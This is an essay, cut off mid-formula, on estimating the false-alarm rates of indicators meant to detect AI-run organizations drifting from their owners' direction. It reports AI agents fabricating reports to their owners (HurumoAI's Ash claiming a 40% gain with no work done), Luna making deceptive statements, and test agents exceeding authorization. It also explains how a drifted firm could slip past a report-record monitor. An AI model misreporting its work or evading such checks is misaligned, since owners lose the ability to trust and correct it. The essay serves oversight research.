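# Measuring the false-alarm rates of drift indicators on organizations known to be faithful

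## Drift indicators and the one error rate that needs no confirmed drift

A drift indicator is a measurement meant to show that an organization run largely by AI systems no longer does what the humans in charge of it direct. It can miss an organization that has drifted or raise a false alarm over one that has not. Researchers can't measure the rate of misses because they would need a set of organizations with confirmed drift, and nobody has one. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires only organizations that have stayed faithful, which are much easier to find, though finding them still takes some work.

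### AI-run organizations and their principals

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or other body in which AI systems make most operating decisions on behalf of its principals. The principals are the humans entitled to direct it, such as a shop's owners, a company's board or the legislature that oversees a public agency.

A few small businesses run by AI agents are already operating. In San Francisco, the start-up Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop, Andon Market, and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna was directed to run a retail business, including managing its two human employees. Andon Labs also put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. According to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google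 Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), that agent was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and try to work out the operational details alone.

An organization can involve many people even when AI agents make "most operating decisions". Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers", but as Fortune (2026) points out, the agents still hire humans for physical work, and the staff of the San Francisco shop have their contracts with Andon Labs. The principals are the people at Andon Labs who may tell Luna what to do, not the shop's employees, its customers, or Anthropic, which supplies the model.

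In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They separate the entity that sets the goals from the system it deploys to achieve them. Here the principals are the entity and the AI-run organization is the system. They also argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Drift is relative in the same way. A company might follow its chief executive's instructions exactly while ignoring its board, so a claim that it has drifted means little until someone names the principals and the direction they gave.

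### What counts as drift

Drift is an organization's lasting departure from what its principals direct it to do. An organization is faithful if, by a stated standard, it has not drifted over a stated period.

A change of course that the principals ordered is not drift, however abrupt it looks from outside. Bad results are not drift either. *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) reports that after about five months, Luna's starting budget had shrunk to a little over $60,000 on revenue of roughly $20,000. The owners had asked for a profit, but a shop that tries to make money and fails is still doing what they asked, and according to SFist they never expected it to be lucrative.

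The direction in that account, SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), was also very thin: spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Direction this thin leaves little to depart from and makes it hard to establish whether drift occurred.

Luna's handling of a late employee is a harder case. Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened, then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab prompted it to search its memory for existing policies. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, also notes that the forgotten rule was Luna's own, not an instruction from the owners. The lapse looks like an error, and nothing in these accounts shows that Luna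 departed from what Andon Labs directed.

The labour-law case comes closer to drift. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour rules, according to etailment, which cites Spiegel Online. The definition of drift does not include motive, so if the owners had given a standing instruction to follow those rules and the lapses continued month after month, the shop would have drifted even if the cause was forgetfulness. The stated standard has to specify how many lapses, over how many months, count as drift.

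### Why researchers expect it

The best-known argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They hold that economies, cultures and states serve human interests through two channels. The explicit channel is what people vote for and choose to buy. The implicit one, which is easier to overlook, is that these systems have always needed human labour and thinking to function. A state that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and its officials can refuse an order. As AI systems replace the people, the implicit channel closes and the explicit one weakens, leaving institutions that "may continue functioning but cease to depend on human participation". Kulveit and colleagues argue that the whole system can drift from human interests without any AI rebelling, even while each AI system follows its local goals as specified.

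Their argument is about whole societies, so applying it to a single firm is a further step, though it seems reasonable to me. Votes may not matter at that scale, but a firm also relies on clerks who balk at a false invoice and managers who resign.

 

An AI-run firm has few or no such people. But its owners keep legal title and can usually switch the agent off, while citizens have no such remedy against an economy. So the argument is a reason to watch AI-run firms, but it provides no estimate of how many will drift.

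Kulveit and colleagues also call for measurement, but they concede that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points" for the degree of alignment. Their proposed economic metrics include the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. Both measure how much AI decides, so every AI-run organization scores high on them by definition. They therefore cannot distinguish AI-run organizations that have drifted from those that are faithful.

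### The evidence in late 2026

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a working AI-run organization that drifted. The public record contains experimental businesses like the two above, and simulations. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a simulated consultancy and software team built to test adherence to a developer's behaviour specification in one-off tasks. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that drift is rare, because AI-run organizations are few and young, their owners watch the best-known ones unusually closely, and a drifted organization that kept producing tidy reports might go unnoticed.

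The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* recounts tests in 2026 in which groups of AI agents acted outside what their evaluators had authorized. Such an episode matters for safety, but it is not organizational drift. The agents had a test task and no standing mandate from principals, and the episode ended with the test. Drift is conduct that persists through ordinary operation while the principals keep giving directions and have chances to correct what they see, and a short test cannot establish that, however alarming the behaviour.

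### An invented indicator: the report-record gap

A drift indicator is a score computed from an organization's records or conduct that is higher when drift is thought more likely. An alarm occurs when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Andon Labs already operates something close to a drift indicator. News Anyway reports that a guardrail system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. A single broken rule is not yet drift, though.

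The report-record gap, an invented indicator, is the share of sampled statements in an organization's reports to its principals that its own records contradict. An auditor draws statements at random from, for example, a year of reports. One might be that the firm paid all its suppliers on time in March. The auditor checks the payment ledger and counts the statement as contradicted if the ledger shows late payments that month. If the records don't cover the matter, the statement doesn't count as contradicted. With 40 sampled statements and 3 contradictions, the gap is 3/40, or 7.5%.

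The indicator is based on the idea that principals steer by reports, and that an organization that has stopped following their directions will often have something to misreport, because an accurate account would invite correction. Something like this gap has already appeared at HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded and staffed almost entirely with AI agents. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how its technology chief, an agent named Ash, reported a 40% rise in mobile performance when no development work had taken place. Ratliff said that 10% of what the agents told him was invented, which is the same sort of quantity as the indicator measures, though his figure was offhand and not the result of an audit.

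HurumoAI also shows why a large gap does not prove drift. The company's main goal was to create an app, and it has one with some users. So its agents seem to have made up a good deal while the firm kept pursuing the goal Ratliff set. If he had also told them to report truthfully, persistent fabrication would itself be a departure, which is another reason to write the standard down first. A gap can also have more mundane causes, such as a clerk correcting a ledger after the report has gone out, or a report rounding a figure that the records give exactly.

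The gap can also miss false reports. Once a HurumoAI agent had made something up, the invention entered its memory and the agent later recalled it as true. If an organization's false reports enter its records in this way, the records and reports will agree and the gap will be small. The gap also covers only statements to principals. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements by Luna and mentions a painter's reaction to its deceptive interactions. Falsehoods told to a tradesman would not count toward the gap unless they also appeared in a report to the owners.

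Suppose that overseers, perhaps a regulator and its auditors, want to use the report-record gap on 200 AI-run firms. They don't know whether these firms, the watched organizations, are faithful. They also have a reference group of 100 organizations that they take to be faithful, and they compute the gap for each one in the same way as they will for the watched organizations.

### The two-by-two table

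Every watched firm has either drifted or stayed faithful, and at a given threshold it either sets off an alarm or does not, which gives four combinations. The table below shows invented counts for the 200 watched firms. The overseers could see only the bottom row, because they do not know which firms have drifted.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Faithful | 9 | 171 | 180 |
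| Total | 21 | 179 | 200 |

Five quantities follow from these counts.

| Quantity | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Probability of an alarm given that the organization is faithful | 9/180 = 5% |
| Specificity | Probability of no alarm given that the organization is faithful | 171/180 = 95% |
| Sensitivity | Probability of an alarm given that the organization has drifted | 12/20 = 60% |
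| Base rate | Share of drifted organizations among those watched | 20/200 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | Probability that an organization has drifted given an alarm | 12/21 ≈ 57% |

The false-alarm rate and specificity add up to one, so measuring either gives the other. Readers can easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. In the example, 5% of the firms in the faithful row set off an alarm, yet 9 of the 21 alarms, or 43%, are false. The 43% is a fraction of the whole alarm column, which includes drifted firms as well as faithful ones.

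In symbols, if $S$ is an organization's score and $t$ the threshold, the false-alarm rate is

$$P(S > t \mid \text{faithful}).$$

This expression involves only faithful organizations, so changing the drifted row of the table does not affect it. If the drifted firms were better at keeping their reports and records consistent, so that only 2 of the 20 set off an alarm, sensitivity would fall from 60% to 10%, and positive predictive value would fall from 57% to 2/11, about 18%. The false-alarm rate would still be 9/180. It would also stay the same if the drifted firms were removed, although every alarm would then be false.

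The reference group is therefore enough to measure the false-alarm rate. The overseers can apply the indicator to its 100 members, count the alarms and divide by 100, without ever having seen a drifted organization. They can also decide in advance on a false-alarm budget, the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, and choose a threshold that stays within it. But a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that the indicator can detect drift, since an indicator that never fires has perfect specificity.

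## Estimating the false-alarm rate from a count of alarms

Suppose the overseers set the threshold for the report-record gap at 10% before seeing any scores from the reference group. An auditor checks 40 statements from each of the 100 reference organizations, so an organization sets off an alarm when its records contradict at least five of its statements. If three organizations set off alarms, and all 100 are assumed to be faithful, the estimated false-alarm rate is 3/100, or 3%.

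A different 100 faithful organizations might easily have produced one alarm or six, so the 3% needs an interval around it. If each organization sets off an alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of alarms $X$ among $n$ organizations follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Faithful organizations surely differ in how tidy their books are. This variation does no harm if the overseers drew the reference group at random from a larger population, because $p$ is then the average rate in that population. Alarms that tend to occur together are a much bigger problem.

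### The exact interval

The interval consists of the values of $p$ that would not make three alarms in 100 too surprising. If $p$ were as low as 0.6%, three or more alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time. If $p$ were as high as 8.5%, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 0.6% to 8.5%. In general, its limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

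Clopper and Pearson introduced this interval in 1934. Statistical software computes $p_L$ as the 2.5% quantile of the beta distribution Beta$(k, n-k+1)$ and $p_U$ as the 97.5% quantile of Beta$(k+1, n-k)$. The 95% means that if many teams of overseers each drew their own reference group and computed an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

So overseers with a false-alarm budget of 5% can't yet conclude that the indicator meets it, even though 3% looks comfortably low.

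Introductory textbooks usually teach a simpler interval based on the normal distribution. Here it gives 3% plus or minus 3.3 percentage points, which includes negative rates. With no alarms, it shrinks to the single value zero, however small the reference group. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the interval can remain inaccurate even with large samples. At a true rate of 0.5% and 592 observations, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 79% of the time.

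They also dislike the Clopper-Pearson interval, which they call "wastefully conservative" because it is often wider than 95% confidence requires. The Wilson interval, one alternative they recommend, gives about 1.0% to 8.5% for three alarms in 100, so here the choice hardly affects the upper limit. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) treats the choice as a trade-off between width and guaranteed coverage, and notes that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals. Overseers who must promise that a rate stays within a budget have a similar reason to accept a wider interval.

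### When there are no alarms

With a high threshold, the reference group may produce no alarms at all. The estimate is then 0%, which is hard to believe, and the upper limit matters more. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent organizations all produce no alarm is $(1-p)^n$. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* shows for small clinical studies, setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper limit:

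$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded to a whole number. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the 3/n rule when they read about complication rates of zero, and gives the rule for series of more than 30 patients.

| Organizations, none with an alarm | 95% upper limit | 3/n |
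|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

An indicator that wrongly flags one faithful organization in eight could still raise no alarms in a sample of 20 faithful organizations. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, the overseers need 59 faithful organizations with no alarms, or 93 with only one alarm. To show that the rate is below 1%, they need 299 with no alarms.

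These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% allowance for error covers true rates above the limit. The interval for three alarms in 100 was two-sided, with 2.5% at each end. Calculated that way, the upper limit for zero alarms in 20 is 16.8%, so anyone who publishes a limit should specify which kind it is. The choice of method also matters more when there are no alarms. The Jeffreys interval, which Brown and colleagues otherwise recommend for small samples, has an upper limit of only 11.7% for zero alarms in 20. They consider its limit too low when there are no alarms, and their modified version raises it to 16.8%.

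A Bayesian would object to relying on upper limits at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using them to be conservative may backfire when the values enter later calculations. Suppose the overseers saw no alarms in 20 reference organizations and then 21 alarms among the 200 watched firms. If they took the upper limit, 13.9%, as the false-alarm rate, they would expect up to 28 false alarms and might dismiss all 21, including any caused by real drift.

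The paper's remedy is to start from an informative prior, a probability distribution that represents what is already known about the rate, and to use the full updated distribution in later calculations. That seems right when such knowledge exists, but very little is known about a new indicator on a new kind of organization. Priors meant to represent ignorance also lead to estimates that differ from one another. After zero alarms in 20, a uniform prior gives an average rate of 4.5%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 2.4%. Overseers without good prior knowledge can at least repeat any later calculation across the whole range of rates consistent with the data.

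### What counts as one observation

All of these formulas need a value for $n$, and an auditor can make it look large in several ways. The auditor in the example checked 4,000 statements from 100 organizations. Repeating the audit every month for a year would also give 1,200 organization-months.

The unit has to match the event whose rate the overseers want to know. An alarm concerns an organization at one check, so the 4,000 statements, which only supply the 100 scores, can't be the unit. An indicator that flagged single decisions could have a false-alarm rate per decision, but an owner couldn't use it to learn how often the firm will come under suspicion. For monthly checks, the organization-month is a reasonable unit. However, 12 months of one organization are not 12 independent observations. If a firm's bookkeeping agent rounds figures carelessly in March, it will probably do so in April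 too.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, a term that, according to the UN Statistics Division, Leslie Kish coined in 1965 for the ratio between the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling design and its variance under simple random sampling. Kish et al. (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, includes a short derivation that carries over directly. Let each of an organization's $m$ monthly results (1 for an alarm, 0 for none) have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the average correlation between two months. The variance of their sum is

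$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2.$$

Independent months would give only $m\sigma^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r.$$

If $r$ is 0, the months are uncorrelated and the design effect is 1. If $r$ is 1, an organization sets off an alarm either every month or never, so 12 months give no more information than one.

For 20 organizations observed over 12 months with $r = 0.5$, the design effect is $1 + 11 \times 0.5 = 6.5$, so the 240 organization-months carry as much information as $240/6.5$, or about 37, independent observations. A second year would raise that figure only to about 38. It can't exceed $20/0.5 = 40$ however long the overseers wait, so they need more organizations.

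The same adjustment works for exact intervals. Korn and Graubard's 1998 method uses the effective sample size in place of the original one in the Clopper-Pearson calculation and also corrects for degrees of freedom, as described in *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, from the statistical software company SAS. US health statisticians also use this method, and CDC's *Health, United States* reports that it performs well for proportions near zero and is generally conservative. If the 240 organization-months contained no alarms, treating them as independent would give an upper limit of 1.2% per month. With 37 effective observations, the limit is 7.8% even before the correction for degrees of freedom.

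When there are no alarms, however, the data don't show how alarms cluster, so the overseers must get $r$ from elsewhere. A design effect is specific to one estimate, as the UN Statistics Division points out, so a value from another indicator may not apply. Counting organizations is safer. If none of the 20 set off an alarm during the year, the chance that a faithful organization does so within a year is at most 13.9%, whatever the correlation between months.

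Reference organizations will also have histories of different lengths, whereas the formula assumes equal lengths, as Lynn and Gabler note. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average length when the lengths vary little, and the longest as a conservative choice. If the average is 12 months and the longest is 36, using the longest reduces the 240 organization-months to about 13 effective observations.

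### Organizations that run on the same model

Counting organizations removes the correlation between months but not the correlation between organizations. A sizable reference group would probably contain many organizations on each of a few models, and organizations on the same model may behave similarly. If one model tends to summarize ledgers loosely, all the organizations that use it will have wider report-record gaps, and an update to the model could widen them all in the same week.

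The design effect covers this case if $m$ is the number of organizations on one model. If the 100 reference organizations run on five models, 20 on each, and $r$ is 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$, which leaves about 21 effective observations. Zero alarms in 100 would then support an upper limit of about 13%, compared with 3% from the simple formula.

No one appears to have measured $r$ for AI-run organizations. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in education lie between 0 and 0.20, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. There is reason to expect higher values for firms that run on the same model, because that model does most of their reading and writing, whereas students in one seminar share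 a teacher and a room. But the firms' different businesses and instructions are a reason to expect lower values.

According to the guide to sample sizes, the number of clusters typically matters more than the number of individuals in each. Here the clusters are models, so adding a sixth model would usually improve the reference group more than adding another 20 organizations on a model it already contains. If every reference organization runs on one model, the data can't show how much the rate varies between models.

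### Repeated checks and several indicators

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but overseers who check every month give each faithful organization 12 chances a year to set off an alarm. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in the year is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} = 11.4\%.$$

Adding indicators has the same effect. If five independent indicators each have a 2% false-alarm rate, a faithful organization has a $1 - 0.98^5 = 9.6\%$ chance of at least one alarm per check. Five indicators at 1% each, checked monthly, give 60 opportunities for a false alarm each year, and the probability of at least one rises to 45%.

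If the same untidy firms set off the alarms month after month, fewer firms face a false alarm over a year. For one indicator with a false-alarm rate of 1% a month, the yearly share of firms affected could be as low as 1%, if every firm that sets off one alarm sets off all 12. It can't exceed 12%, the sum of the monthly rates, however the months are related. Such correlation doesn't change the expected number of false alarms. At 1% a month, 200 watched firms will produce up to two a month on average, and somebody has to investigate each one.

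Researchers who look for anomalies in images have the same problem on a larger scale, because they often test every pixel. *Image Anomalies* (Ehret, Davy and colleagues, 2018) recommends choosing a tolerable number of false alarms for the whole image and dividing it by the number of tests to get the rate allowed for each. Overseers could do the same for a year of monitoring. If they check five indicators at 200 firms every month, they run 12,000 tests a year, so tolerating five false alarms a year allows each test a rate of 1 in 2,400.

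The arithmetic is sound, but verifying such a low rate would take about 7,200 independent observations without an alarm. A reference group of 100 organizations can't provide that many. Image researchers manage with fewer observations by assuming a statistical model of the normal background and computing the tail probability from it, but nobody has a comparably trustworthy model of how a faithful AI-run firm behaves.

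### A rate per organization-year

Measuring the yearly rate directly is often simpler. The overseers run the full monitoring schedule on the reference group for a year, with every indicator and every monthly check, and count the organizations that set off at least one alarm. Three such organizations in 100 give an estimate of 3% per organization-year, with the same interval of 0.6% to 8.5%. The overseers don't need to know how months or indicators correlate, because the count already reflects those correlations. They still need to allow for organizations that share a model.

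Direct counting also avoids a problem with the 3/n rule. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several of the rule's upper limits gives a result more conservative than the stated 5% level. Suppose five indicators each produce no alarms in the same 100 organizations. Adding their five upper limits gives about 15%, but no organization set off any alarm, so the 95% upper limit for the whole set is 3.0%.

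A yearly false-alarm rate takes a year to observe, and it applies only to the checking schedule and set of indicators that produced it. If the overseers switch to weekly checks or add a sixth indicator, they have to measure the rate again, or at least recompute the scores from stored records.

### The average time to a false alarm

Factories monitor production with control charts, which plot a measurement over time and signal when it crosses a limit. Engineers usually describe how often a chart gives false alarms by its average run length, the mean number of checks until it signals when nothing has gone wrong. If each check independently has probability $p$ of a false alarm, the average run length is $1/p$. With monthly checks and a 1% false-alarm rate, the first false alarm takes 100 months on average, or a little over eight years.

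That average of one false alarm in eight years can mislead an owner, because the waiting times vary widely. Half of all faithful organizations would have a false alarm within 69 months, and 11.4% would have one within the first year.

The average time to a false alarm is more useful when the score depends on earlier months. A cumulative-sum chart, for example, adds up small excesses from month to month, so a persistent gap of 8% eventually sets off an alarm even though no single month looks unusual. The chance of a false alarm in any month then depends on the score so far, so no single monthly rate describes the chart, but the average time to a false alarm still does.

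Estimating the average wait for a false alarm from a short study requires assuming that the rate is constant over time. If 100 faithful organizations go a year without an alarm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 alarms per 100 organization-years, which implies an average wait of at least 33 years. But no organization in the study would have run for more than a year, so the study would provide little evidence of how the indicator behaves on a firm in its fifth year, when its records are longer and its agents have gone through several model updates.

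### Tests that remain valid under continuous checking

With a fixed threshold and independent monthly checks, a false alarm is certain eventually. Some sequential tests instead limit the probability that a faithful organization ever triggers one, no matter how often the overseers check.

The score works like a gambler's capital in a fair game. It starts at 1, and after each observation the overseers multiply it by a factor that, for a faithful organization, has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that happened before. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then guarantees that the score has at most an $\alpha$ probability of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. If the alarm goes off at 20, a faithful organization has at most a 5% chance of ever setting it off.

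For the report-record gap, suppose a faithful organization's records contradict at most 5% of its statements, and the overseers want to detect a rate of 15%. They multiply the score by $0.15/0.05 = 3$ for each contradicted statement and by $0.85/0.95 \approx 0.895$ for each of the others. At a true rate of 5%, the expected factor is $0.05 \times 3 + 0.95 \times 0.895$, which is 1. Three contradictions among the first month's 40 statements would bring the score down to 0.44. Six would raise it to 16.6, just short of an alarm, and seven to 56.

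This method is attractive to a regulator who wants to look at the data every day. But its guarantee assumes a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, so it wouldn't hold for any faithful firms whose untidy ledgers give them a true rate of 8%. The regulator would also have to learn that limit from a reference group, so the method still requires measuring the false-alarm rate.

The score can also be slow to detect drift that begins late. After a year at exactly 5%, it would have fallen to about 3 in 100 billion. If the firm then drifted and its rate rose to 15%, the score would grow about 16.6-fold a month and take ten months to reach 20. On a cumulative-sum chart, the score can't fall below its starting level, so drift shows up much sooner. But a false alarm becomes certain in the long run, and the overseers can control only the average time until it happens. Since an organization can drift at any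 age, the chart seems the better choice for routine monitoring, and the lifetime guarantee suits cases where a single false alarm would be very harmful.

### Why the threshold needs separate data

Everything so far assumes that the overseers fixed the threshold before they saw the scores they used to measure the rate. If they had set it at the highest of the 100 reference scores, they would necessarily have counted zero alarms, but the next faithful organization would still have about a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding the threshold.

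Much larger errors arise when overseers try several versions of an indicator and keep the one that looks best. Suppose they try ten versions on 20 faithful organizations, and every version has a true false-alarm rate of 15%. Each version has a 4% chance of producing no alarms, but if the versions are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one of the ten produces none. The overseers would choose that version and report an upper limit of 13.9%, which is below the true rate. The limit is supposed to be too low at most 5% of the time, but it would be too low in a third of such searches. Versions of one indicator usually overlap, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

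The standard remedy is to divide the reference group. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) train a scoring algorithm on one part of a clean data set and evaluate its scores on the part they held back. Overseers can likewise design the indicator and choose its threshold using some organizations, then count alarms on others. They should keep each organization entirely on one side of the split, because a firm's scores in January and June resemble each other. If there are enough models, it is even better to keep all organizations that use the same model on the same side.

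When faithful organizations are scarce, splitting them noticeably raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If 50 of the 100 are used to design the indicator, zero alarms among the remaining 50 give an upper limit of 5.8% instead of 3.0%. Bates and colleagues construct an upper limit that holds for every possible threshold at once, so the overseers can choose any threshold after seeing the held-back scores. This makes the limit higher. With 1,000 held-back scores and 90% confidence, one version of their adjustment raises a nominal 2.5% to about 3.8%. The adjustment covers only the choice of threshold, so the overseers must still choose the indicator using other data.

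## Setting a threshold to meet a false-alarm budget

The 10% threshold on the report-record gap was arbitrary. Overseers with a false-alarm budget can instead use the lowest threshold that stays within it, because lowering the threshold never catches fewer drifted firms. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved a general version of this problem in 1933, assuming the tester knows exactly how both groups, here faithful and drifted firms, behave. Overseers of AI-run organizations have data only on the faithful ones, so they can meet the budget but can't tell whether they are catching as much drift as it allows.

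### The best test when both distributions are known

Let $x$ be everything the overseers observe about an organization and $\alpha$ their false-alarm budget. The Neyman-Pearson problem is to decide which values of $x$ should raise an alarm so as to

$$\text{minimize } P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{drifted}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{faithful}) \le \alpha.$$

The solution is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Rigollet and Tong (2018) state in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*. It uses the likelihood ratio

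$$L(x) = \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

where $f_1(x)$ is the probability (or density) of observing $x$ at a drifted organization and $f_0(x)$ the same for a faithful one. The best test raises an alarm when $L(x)$ exceeds a cutoff, and the budget determines the cutoff. The reasoning is that flagging a particular $x$ costs $f_0(x)$ in false alarms and gains $f_1(x)$ in detections. So the overseers should flag the values with the most detection per unit of false alarm until the budget runs out.

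For the report-record gap, suppose that records contradict 5% of statements at faithful firms and 15% at drifted ones, and that an auditor checks 40 statements per firm. Each additional contradiction multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 3.4, so the best test flags firms with many contradictions. With a 5% false-alarm budget, the threshold is five contradictions, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a sensitivity of 74%. The optimal test under the Neyman-Pearson lemma would use the remaining 0.2 percentage points by also flagging about 2% of the firms with exactly four contradictions, chosen at random, but few regulators would want to explain that random choice to a firm's owner.

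The test doesn't depend on the base rate. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* describes the Neyman-Pearson criterion as being for cases with unknown prior probabilities, which fits drift well. But the test depends on $f_1$. Rigollet and Tong point out that nobody can compute the optimal test from data alone, since it requires both distributions. They approximate it using samples from both groups, but overseers have a sample from only one.

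Suppose that drifted firms contradict themselves in only 1% of statements, less often than faithful ones, because their inventions enter their own records, as happened at HurumoAI. The likelihood ratio then falls with each contradiction, so the best test flags firms with no contradictions. To stay within the 5% false-alarm budget, it flags only about 39% of these firms, chosen at random. It catches 26% of drifted firms, whereas the old rule of flagging firms with five or more contradictions would catch fewer than 1 in 10,000. Faithful firms behave identically in both cases, so the overseers could not choose between the tests using data on faithful firms alone, however much they had.

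They don't need to know $f_1$ exactly to choose the test, though. In this example, any contradiction rate above 5% among drifted firms leads to the same test, so it is enough to know that the rate is above 5%. The test's sensitivity does depend on the rate. It is 74% if the rate is 15%, but only 21% if the rate is 8%.

### What claims of optimality assume

Zhao and Saligrama (2009), in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, describe a test that learns from normal cases alone. It measures how far a new case lies from its $K$-th nearest neighbour among the normal cases, computes the share of normal cases that are at least as isolated, and declares an anomaly if that share is at most $\alpha$. They prove that with enough data no other test at the same false-alarm level detects more anomalies.

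The proof assumes that anomalies come from a mixture of the normal distribution and a second distribution that is already known. In the simplest version, the second distribution is uniform, so its anomalies are equally likely anywhere in the space of possible observations. Can and Ozkan (2020), in *A Neural Network Approach for Online Nonlinear Neyman-Pearson Classification*, call this the usual approach when anomalies are too rare to provide data and too unpredictable to describe in advance. If $f_1$ is constant, the likelihood ratio is largest where normal cases are rarest. The best test then flags everything outside the minimum volume set, which is the smallest region that holds a share $1-\alpha$ of the normal cases.

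A uniform distribution is meant to assume nothing in particular about drifted firms, but what it implies depends on how the auditor expresses the measurement. If the firms' gaps are uniform between 1% and 100%, about half of the firms have a gap above 50%. The auditor could equally record the number of statements per contradiction, which is the reciprocal of the gap and also runs from 1 to 100. If that number is uniform, about half of the firms have a gap below 2%.

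Le Lan and Dinh (2021) prove a much more general result in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Infinitely many regions hold 95% of the normal cases, and a method has to pick one. Methods that pick the region where normal cases are densest give different answers after a reversible change of coordinates, even though the change loses no information. A suitable change can make every case equally dense, so that none stands out, or reverse the order of the cases by density. Le Lan and Dinh show that even a perfect model of the normal cases can fail to flag anomalies for this reason. Many earlier researchers had blamed imprecise estimates when models trained on one collection of images failed to flag images from a very different collection.

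*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion from learning theory. It finds that the learnability of detecting unseen kinds of data is "not distribution-free", meaning that such detection can be learned only under certain conditions on the distributions involved.

Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating prior knowledge about anomalies explicitly. The report-record gap is a crude way to do this, since it relies on the assumption that drifted firms misreport more often than faithful ones. The assumption may be false, but an auditor or owner can understand and dispute it, which is hard to do with a uniform distribution over several hundred features of a firm's records.

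### The umbrella algorithm

Overseers can still meet the budget. The obvious way is to set the threshold so that 5% of the reference scores exceed it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this naive rule in a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each. About half of the observations came from a normal distribution with mean 0, which represents the faithful group here, and the rest came from one with mean 2. In each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the sampled scores in the first group exceeded.

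Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%, because the 95th percentile of a sample falls below the true one about as often as above it. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over five subsets of the data, did no better.

Tong and colleagues' umbrella algorithm, so called because it works with any method that produces a score, leaves a margin for this sampling error. For drift, it would run as follows:

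1. The overseers set aside $n$ faithful organizations that they did not use to design the indicator.
2. They compute the indicator for each one and sort the scores in ascending order, $T_{(1)} \le T_{(2)} \le \dots \le T_{(n)}$.
3. For each rank $k$, they calculate a bound $v(k)$ on the probability that a threshold at $T_{(k)}$ breaks the budget.
4. They choose the smallest $k$ for which $v(k)$ is at most $\delta$, a small tolerance such as 5%, and raise an alarm on any firm that scores above $T_{(k)}$.

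The bound in the third step is

$$v(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{n-j}.$$

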